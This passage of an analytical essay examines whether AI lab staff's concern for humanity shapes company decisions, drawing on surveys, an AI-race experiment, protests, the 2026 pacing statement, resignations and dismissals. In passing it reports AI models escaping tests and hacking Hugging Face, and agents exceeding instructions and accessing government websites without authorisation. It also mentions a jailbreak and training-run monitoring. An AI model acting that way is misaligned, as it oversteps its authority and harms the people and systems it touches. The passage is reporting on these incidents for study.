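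Another survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. This is good news for safety teams, but it also means that most respondents had not been asked to support something they thought would hold back progress. Groups of respondents also disagreed widely. On a five-point scale, safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. How much a lab's staff worry about catastrophe may therefore depend heavily on whom it hires.

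Researchers also seem more willing to accept rules about how to build AI than rules against building it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers only AI systems that could have experiences of their own. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI researchers gave an average rating of 0.79 to the idea that developers should put safeguards in place now, but −0.70 to the idea that developers should never build such systems. They were also less willing than the public to have governments discourage development, with an average of −0.53 compared with the public's 0.30.

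For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs and four who had left them. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them.

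The objections to red lines were often practical. One lab researcher thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another thought a ban might block useful progress by stopping a system that would have turned out to be harmless. These researchers could vote against a cautious colleague's proposal even if they shared that colleague's concern for humanity.

Field and colleagues also asked whether labs would release AI systems that could substantially speed up AI research. Twelve interviewees mentioned competitive advantage as a reason to withhold them, ten mentioned limited computing power, and only six mentioned security or the danger of the capabilities spreading. People who know the industry expect a lab that keeps a powerful model to itself to have commercial reasons, even if the decision looks cautious. A startup founder doubted that labs would withhold such models at all, because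 "holding a model back is expensive" and labs need to show investors growing revenue.

Staff at the labs said they could discuss the dangers freely, and one was impressed that leaders raised the subject themselves. This makes it less likely that labs keep racing simply because nobody inside dares to mention the risk. But only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the researchers recruited ten of them through personal networks and recommendations.

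Concern among lab staff had become much more visible by July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The statement did not commit signatories to refuse any work. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, so most employees probably took little career risk by signing.

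In 2019, researchers were asked about leaving an employer that took on a weapons project. They could object to such a project by asking the company to drop one customer. The interviewees in 2025 worried most about automating AI research, which frontier labs were openly trying to do. A researcher who objects to that has to oppose the company's main plan, so the 31% from 2019 is a poor guide to how many would.

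### Why stated intentions overstate action

A researcher who resigns can lose a large salary, shares in the company, a work visa and the chance to influence what happens next, none of which is at risk when answering a questionnaire. Researchers may also expect someone else to take over the work, in which case resigning would leave the public no safer. Labs use the same reasoning when they keep building because they expect a rival to build anyway.

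Real dilemmas are also less clear than those in surveys. Survey respondents may read that an organisation has decided to build autonomous weapons, while an employee is more likely to learn that a test will finish a little late, or that a safeguard will cover most but not all users. Each decision may seem too small to resign over, and accepting several may make it harder to object to the next.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how people can object to something and still not stop it. The carmaker installed software that reduced pollution only when it detected an official test. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports that some engineers complained to their managers but did not go to the authorities. In the 2019 survey, most opponents of weapons work also said they would raise their concerns with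 a superior. That promise is easier to believe than a promise to resign, because employees risk less by keeping it.

To measure the gap, researchers would have to ask people what they would do and then observe the same people when their employer made the disputed decision. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their results cannot show how many would have followed through. The 31% is probably closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It could still be too low in some situations, because resigning is less frightening and more likely to work when many colleagues do it together.

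### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

If people's values influence their work, reminding them of those values might change what they do. McNamara and colleagues tested this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

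Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas about topics such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

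The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. Excluding two students who had probably not read the code properly did not change this result.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen case. In the published counts, 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write the software that cheated the test. Of these, 21 had seen the code of ethics and 21 had not. Yet 100 of the 105 said ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation. Most people can agree with such a general statement and still disagree about what to do when a manager wants the software finished.

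Knowing about a real case may have had more influence. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the test said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggested that developers might make better decisions if they could connect those decisions to the consequences of similar ones. But the researchers did not randomly choose which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

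The experiment is only weak evidence that values don't matter. The comparison group also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the test measured only what the written code of ethics added to that message. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the study could also easily have missed a change of ten percentage points in a single decision. Some earlier studies in other professions found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code of ethics, while others found no effect.

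McNamara and colleagues also measured intentions rather than actions. In early interviews, a few software engineering researchers were reluctant to discuss ethical decisions they had faced, so the team adapted most of its dilemmas from ones posted online. Nobody in the study lost money, annoyed a manager or missed a deadline by choosing the more ethical action. A code of ethics that had no effect under those conditions would be unlikely, on its own, to change a decision that carried such consequences, though it might help an employee justify a refusal she already wanted to make.

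### A race for real money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested behaviour more directly. They recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and paired them. Each player ran an imaginary company racing the other player's to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

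In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half steps. The players then saw each other's choices, earnings, risk and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

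Players also earned a little in each round:

| | The rival plays Safe | The rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| The player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe therefore paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. But it risked a setback, which would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

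The payoffs gave players a reason to choose Unsafe even when recklessness could sharply reduce their earnings. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. But a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe, and a player who made one could expect about 99 units even in the 90% group.

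Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race.

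The researchers added the 10% group after their first results differed from their model's predictions. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two groups. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% reduced Unsafe choices by only about eight percentage points.

### How players responded to each other

After their original predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rivals. If the rival had played Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. This would raise an even chance of playing Unsafe to roughly 65% to 70%.

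The effect was weaker in the model that the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. The odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent response to a rival may therefore come from differences between pairs that persisted throughout the race.

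The evidence that falling behind makes people more likely to choose Unsafe is less convincing than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one version of the main analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates showed the opposite, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Earlier contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han cite make the idea more plausible, because people in them took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize.

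Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these patterns as proof of cause and effect, because each choice could depend on everything that had happened earlier in the race. Everyone also had a rival and faced the same competitive rules. Without a comparison group in which each person developed the technology without a rival, the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

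The researchers also simulated populations of players in which more profitable strategies tended to spread. When profit strongly influenced which strategies spread, the most successful one was to always play Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival at 60%, and to start with Safe and then copy the rival at 90%. But the simulation matched the real players best when profit had very little influence, so much of what people did probably wasn't careful calculation.

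For AI labs, the most useful result is that people tended to copy their rivals. If this holds outside the experiment, a company that is reckless or visibly cautious could encourage others to act the same way. This could happen even if people don't care about their rivals, because they might feel less pressure to take risks when the other side is being careful.

The experiment can't show whether concern for others makes a race safer, because the danger fell only on the player who took the risk. An Unsafe move could help deprive the rival of a £2 prize, but it could not cause the rival a setback or harm anyone outside the game. The players were not AI developers. Their average age was 28, and 44% came from South Africa. They had no colleagues, investors or public reputation to think about.

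### An experiment that would test the motive directly

A better test could keep the same race but change who bears the loss from a setback. In one version, a setback would wipe out the player's own earnings, as before. In another, it would wipe out the earnings of people who were not racing, or cancel a donation to charity. If the expected loss were the same in both versions, the difference in Unsafe play would show how people weigh harm to others against harm to themselves.

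Before the race, each player could divide some money between themselves and a stranger. Researchers could use the split to estimate how much weight the player gave to another person's payoff, which formal race models usually have to assume. They could then check whether players who gave more were also more careful in the race, and whether they stayed careful after a rival played Unsafe.

Another variation could draw on the race models. In some pairs, the harm to outsiders would depend only on the more reckless player, so playing Safe would protect nobody once the rival was fully reckless. In other pairs, every Unsafe move would add to the danger, so one careful player could still reduce it. People who weigh consequences should become less careful in the first case than in the second. Someone who kept playing Safe when it protected nobody would be acting more like an engineer who refuses to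 do something she thinks is wrong.

Group loyalty needs a separate test, because it could make people either more careful or more competitive. Researchers could tell some pairs that they belonged to the same profession and others that they represented opposing teams. They could also let some players see how generously their rival had divided the money. If players became more careful only when they saw that their rival was generous, this would support the idea that good motives help labs cooperate mainly when others can recognise them.

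Some people should also play without a rival, which would show how much competition adds to the danger. Asking everyone beforehand how often they expect to play Safe would directly measure the gap between their intentions and actions.

The experiment would need roughly 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference in Unsafe play between the 10% and 60% groups. That difference was only just significant with about 100 people in each. The experiment would probably need more than 135 per group because paired players influence each other. Researchers could test all the variations on members of the public and repeat the most informative ones with staff from AI labs.

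Even then, a prize of a few pounds would be a poor substitute for the money and influence at stake in a real AI race. Concern for others might strongly affect developers' choices when the prize is small, but not when acting on it means giving up far more. But if developers took the same risks with strangers' money as with their own when only £2 was at stake, there would be less reason to expect concern for others to restrain them when they had far more to lose.

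## What employees can change by leaving or speaking out

Some AI workers have already left jobs on principle. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, cites a small 2019 survey of British technology workers. Among those who worked in AI, 16% had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. In a separate survey that year, a higher share of machine learning researchers, 31%, said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons, but the two surveys asked different people about different things.

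Employees do leave, but whether their employer then changes course depends on how much it needs them and on what those who stay are willing to say.

### Where staff get their influence

Belfield studied activism in the AI community between 2013 and 2019 and explained it partly through bargaining power. A side in a dispute has this power if it can make disagreement harmful to the other side and can withstand the harm to itself.

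AI researchers could leave or speak out because their skills were scarce. Estimates of how many people had these skills ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Someone with that salary can save enough to quit and will probably find another well-paid job. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, said in 2019 that each researcher had a lot of power because there weren't enough of them. He advised them to "vote with their feet".

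These employees are also hard for a lab to replace. Its products need constant upkeep and its research depends on people who know the systems well, so managers can't wait out a long dispute with only a few staff.

If one engineer refuses a task, a colleague may do it instead, so staff have more influence when many refuse together. Belfield thought a shared culture made this easier. AI researchers went to the same few conferences, published on the same sites and had strong norms of responsibility, and company mailing lists helped them organise. In April 2018, 50 researchers used these ties to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

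Staff also know things that outsiders don't, such as which tests a lab skipped and which results caused concern, and politicians take them seriously as experts. But many have signed non-disclosure agreements, which can stop them from speaking publicly even after they leave, and few belong to a union. Belfield therefore thought the rules of bargaining still favoured employers, even though the job market favoured staff.

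Belfield also warned that the job market could change. Universities were training more specialists, and newcomers might not share the older researchers' culture. By 2026, leading labs believed they could be close to automating AI research, which would probably also reduce staff influence. A lab whose AI systems do much of its research depends less on its employees. Employees who fear automated research may therefore have the most bargaining power while labs still need them to build it.

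Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that staff matter partly because governments have reasons not to restrain companies that add to national power. Reis proposes that researchers work with AI staff to design tools and practices that help staff think about how others use their work, and perhaps resist together. Nobody has tested whether this would change what staff do. In the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, showing developers a code of ethics did not measurably change their decisions, so reflection alone may not be enough.

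### What Google's staff won and lost

Google's Project Maven is the best-known case of AI workers changing a company's decision. In March 2018, news broke that Google was helping the US Department of Defense use AI to analyse drone footage. In April, 3,000 employees signed an open letter opposing the work. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October, it also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

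Google said it would give up the contract within about two months of staff objecting to it, which is fairly strong evidence that they made a difference. Publicity probably helped. Belfield points out that Google depends on the general public, whereas Palantir sells mainly to large clients. Google's managers may have worried more about reputation and recruitment than about the ethics of drone warfare. But the employees' objections created much of the pressure on both, so the employees' motives could change the decision even if the managers' ethical views stayed the same.

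The employees also had the advantage of opposing something new. Belfield compares them to veto players, people who must agree before the status quo can change. At the time, few leading American AI organisations worked on autonomous weapons. The government and some managers wanted more cooperation with the military, and staff could block it by refusing to take part. Employees who want to slow the AI race are in a weaker position because their labs are already racing.

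Google's staff soon found they had to fight each new project separately. In August 2018, they learned about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and circulated another open letter. Two anonymous employees wrote that protests by individual staff could not be the only safeguard against unethical decisions, and called the process "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Protests at other companies against contracts with US immigration agencies had less clear results.

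The policy that came out of the Maven protest did not last either. In its 2018 principles, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it removed both promises in February 2025. The employees had won a decision and a written policy, but no say in later changes to that policy.

Reis cites some evidence, mostly from outside academic journals, that large AI companies have recently taken on more military work with less resistance from staff. Some employees still objected, including Google and Amazon workers who published a letter, though anonymously, urging their employers to cancel a contract with Israel. The 2018 protest may have delayed Google's military work by several years but not prevented it.

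### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The largest joint action by frontier lab employees in 2026 was much less confrontational. On 28 July, 1,134 people released a statement about the speed of AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The count on the *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website later rose to 1,171. Of these, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by former OpenAI employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

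The signatories warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They thought society might need more time, but that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

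The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They asked nothing of their own employers, so no lab had to delay a training run, allow more time for tests or publish more about its failures. They also did not say what they would do if a lab refused to cooperate with a future agreement. Google's staff, by contrast, had asked their company to give up a specific contract.

The signatories also make it hard to see the statement as staff pressuring management. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, they included Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. These leaders could have changed some of their own labs' practices without waiting for the government. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of another lab, Thinking Machines,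 signed but added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Asking the government first is still reasonable if no lab can safely slow down alone. Schulman also hoped that the statement would create "common knowledge", meaning that people in each lab would know about the others' concern and know that the others knew about theirs. This could help if the labs are in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it expected the others to do the same. But the signatures showed only that people at rival labs wanted the option to slow down, not that their companies would use it.

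On the day of the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Soon afterwards, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) attributed the pauses partly to growing concern among staff.

But incidents involving the companies' own models could also explain their response. A week before the release, OpenAI had disclosed that its escaped test models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman was answering questions raised by that incident when he talked about pacing. Both companies also said they were pausing to investigate such incidents. They might have paused without the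 staff statement, and the pauses did not last. Nolan reported that on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

The statement had a much clearer effect on public debate than on any particular training run or release. It gave politicians a specific request and showed them that concern about the speed of AI was common inside the companies. It may also have made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down, since their own researchers had just done so.

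### The resignations of 2026

People had been leaving AI labs in protest for years, most of them from OpenAI. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safety guardrails publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. Coxon, a researcher, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his resignation post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

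Coxon gave different explanations for the two labs. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, in his view, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build the technology first. If he was right about Anthropic, making its staff more worried might not slow it down, because their concern for humanity had become a reason to race.

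Two senior Anthropic employees then supported parts of Coxon's account without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees tended to be more worried the more senior they were. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled former employee.

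The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to the News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same bill. The speaker of the New York City Council also invited Coxon to testify in October about a package of AI bills, as The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Attention like this could eventually change what labs do, but only if lawmakers pass binding rules.

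There is less evidence that Coxon changed anything inside Anthropic. The company decided in November, after he had left, to delay its next pretraining run. That decision also followed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's own incidents and the wider debate about pacing, so the timing doesn't show that his resignation contributed.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in early October, was closer to the company's safety decisions. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to the News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted labs to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant.

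Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. It had paused some training before the essay appeared, so Robinson's departure can't explain that pause.

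Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. If so, most of its staff joined after ChatGPT made the company famous, and Belfield's question about whether newcomers would share the older researchers' values applies to most of them.

### What people give up when they leave

Large salaries make it easier to resign, but shares in the company can make resigning much more expensive. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any that haven't vested when they leave. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic whistleblower Jacob Coxon gave up his equity. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, reportedly at a valuation that could approach $2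 trillion.

The timing is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, since waiting two months would have earned him a lot of money. His case also shows that equity doesn't stop everyone from leaving. How many people stay for the money is unknown, because they have little reason to say so. Comparing resignations before and after shares vest would be one way to find out, but nobody has published those figures.

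Equity may also affect people who never think about leaving. An employee who owns part of a lab gets richer if it wins, which increases the value of winning in the simple two-lab race. She may care as much as ever about a catastrophe and still find arguments for moving quickly a little more convincing.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks employees should leave or speak out. In *Bengio*, an essay published on 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed researchers he had trained or whose work built on his. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with getting the next model ready to ship. He thought that none of the companies, and neither the United States nor China, was prepared to build advanced AI safely.

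Bengio also warned about motivated reasoning. For years, he had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would solve them, because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. Someone at a frontier lab might, for a similar reason, believe that a worse person would take her place if she left. The belief could be true, but it is also convenient for someone with a fascinating, well-paid job.

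Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and used the essay to recruit for it. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work. LawZero gives employees who leave another place to work, but they would still have to decide whether a much smaller organisation could influence what the leading labs build.

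Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay at a lab, particularly the information and resources available there. Another is the risk that departures leave a less cautious workforce. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers he knows feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

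An example shows when this worry is justified. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would object to a rushed release, and 100 of those 300 resign. If the lab replaces them and only one in ten of the new people would object, the number of objectors falls to 210 and the lab works about as fast as before. If the lab can't find replacements, 200 of its 900 remaining researchers would object. The share of objectors falls nearly as much, but the lab also has a tenth fewer researchers, which may slow it down.

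A resignation slows a lab more when skills are scarce, which is also how Belfield explained staff power. The effect also depends on the person's job. Coxon worked on pretraining, so the lab lost someone who made models more capable. When a safety researcher leaves, the next model may arrive just as soon but with less testing. Either might join a rival, which would move the work without reducing it.

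A threat to leave can be more useful than leaving, because managers can still change their plans to prevent the loss. If worried employees leave one at a time, each departure attracts some attention, but the lab never faces the loss of many people at once. A few hundred researchers could have more influence if they jointly named a decision that would make them resign and were willing to follow through.

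The public response to Coxon suggests that employees who leave and those who stay can help each other. He could criticise both companies freely, while Hubinger and Marks could confirm that the fear was common among people still building the technology. It also helped that Anthropic tolerated what they wrote. An employee at a less tolerant company might have to choose between silence and resignation.

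Benton chose to leave but keep working on the labs' safety. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He doubted that governments would restrain AI while only the companies could see how fast it was advancing, and he hoped to show that outside checks were possible. Working at METR could preserve some of the influence that safety researchers usually lose when they leave. But METR depends on labs sharing information and on employees feeling able to talk to it.

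### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, she had also coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular.

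OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct. A week later, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published details of what each person did.

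In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) presents the researchers' accounts alongside OpenAI's. Korbak said the company told him verbally, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Korbak and colleagues added that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

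Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow enough of a model's reasoning to notice when something is wrong. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They denied leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press.

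Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A lab has good reasons to protect confidential information, including safety reasons, and an employee who cares about safety can still break a legitimate rule. But OpenAI has not explained which rules these employees allegedly broke, and the employees say the policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while they worked on it. Both accounts could be partly true if managers and researchers understood those unfinished policies differently.

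The dismissals could discourage others from speaking out even if OpenAI was right to make them. Korbak and colleagues warned that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested the claim. Still, employees might understandably hesitate after watching colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with outsiders or handling of information that those colleagues considered part of their work. A year earlier, lab staff interviewed by Field and colleagues had said they could discuss AI's dangers freely. Sharing confidential details about those dangers with an outside evaluator may now seem much riskier.

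Signing "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI endorsed, had been far safer. Signatories told the public they were worried without having to reveal anything about a particular model. Korbak and Balesni worked on outside scrutiny and agreements between companies, both of which require people to share sensitive information. Labs that want to restrain themselves together will need that kind of work, because none can rely on a rival's promises without a way to check them.

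In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep the promise Altman made publicly on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access to the company, like an employee's. They also asked OpenAI to set out exactly how its staff may work with these evaluators. Clear rules would let OpenAI protect its secrets and let employees raise concerns without guessing whether they might lose their jobs for it.

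## When companies held back at a cost

In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. It confirmed the delay the day before Altman's keynote at its annual developer conference (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

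Staff seem to have changed a particular release here, whereas the July statement on pacing was not aimed at one. But a model that takes actions its users never authorised is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. To judge whether a decision like this shows concern for others, we need to know what the company did, what it gave up, what else could explain the choice, and whether outsiders could check its account.

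### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already restricted one model that summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company used internally on a limited scale. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to write new tests. This probably took some of its researchers' time but cost the company little revenue.

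The August pause went further. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this late stage of training, models learn through trial, error and feedback. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

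The monitoring that OpenAI introduced may burden the company more than the pause did. SmarterX estimated that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being watched, which over a year equals about ten weeks of those models' use. OpenAI designed the system to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Fortune reported that staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

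OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

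During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Both pauses followed failures that even a selfish company could hardly have ignored. Concern for the public might have made the pauses longer or the new safeguards stricter, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the minimum response would have been. Outsiders also have better evidence of the failures than of the response. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but the public relies mainly on OpenAI's statements for what the pauses covered.

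By September, OpenAI also had a practical reason to train less. Heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had left it so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). At about the same time, Altman was telling staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. A company that is turning customers away loses less by pausing a training run, because it may be able to use some of the same chips to serve them.

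OpenAI pressed ahead with GPT-6 Astra. In August, the company had preliminary evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs as its capabilities grow. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, and Siddiqui reported that such rapid launches were adding to unease inside the company. Further tests may have shown that Astra was safe enough to release. But the August pause delayed OpenAI's products by weeks at most, and the company had begun training a more powerful model before the end of that month.

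### Delayed and restricted releases

Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team at the company worried that the model might reach AGI. Their worries held up a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese account of an investigation by the news site The Information. GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI. The episode is good evidence that the team was sincere, because it is hard to see what its members gained by delaying the money. It also shows that sincere concern can be mistaken and can hold up significant funding.

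In April 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that was good at finding security flaws in software, so it first offered the model only to selected organisations that could use it to fix those flaws. About two months later, it offered the public Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards. The restriction gave defenders a head start and presumably cost Anthropic some sales, but it also advertised how powerful the model was. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, thought the announcement was probably something between marketing hype and appropriate caution.

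In June, Anthropic shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launching them, but it had little choice. Amazon, one of its biggest investors, had told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Trump administration then imposed export controls on both models. We therefore can't infer Anthropic's motives from the withdrawal, though it could look like restraint to someone who saw only when the models were available.

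In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic had made real sacrifices for safety, but that legitimate outside considerations had forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

### The Pentagon contract

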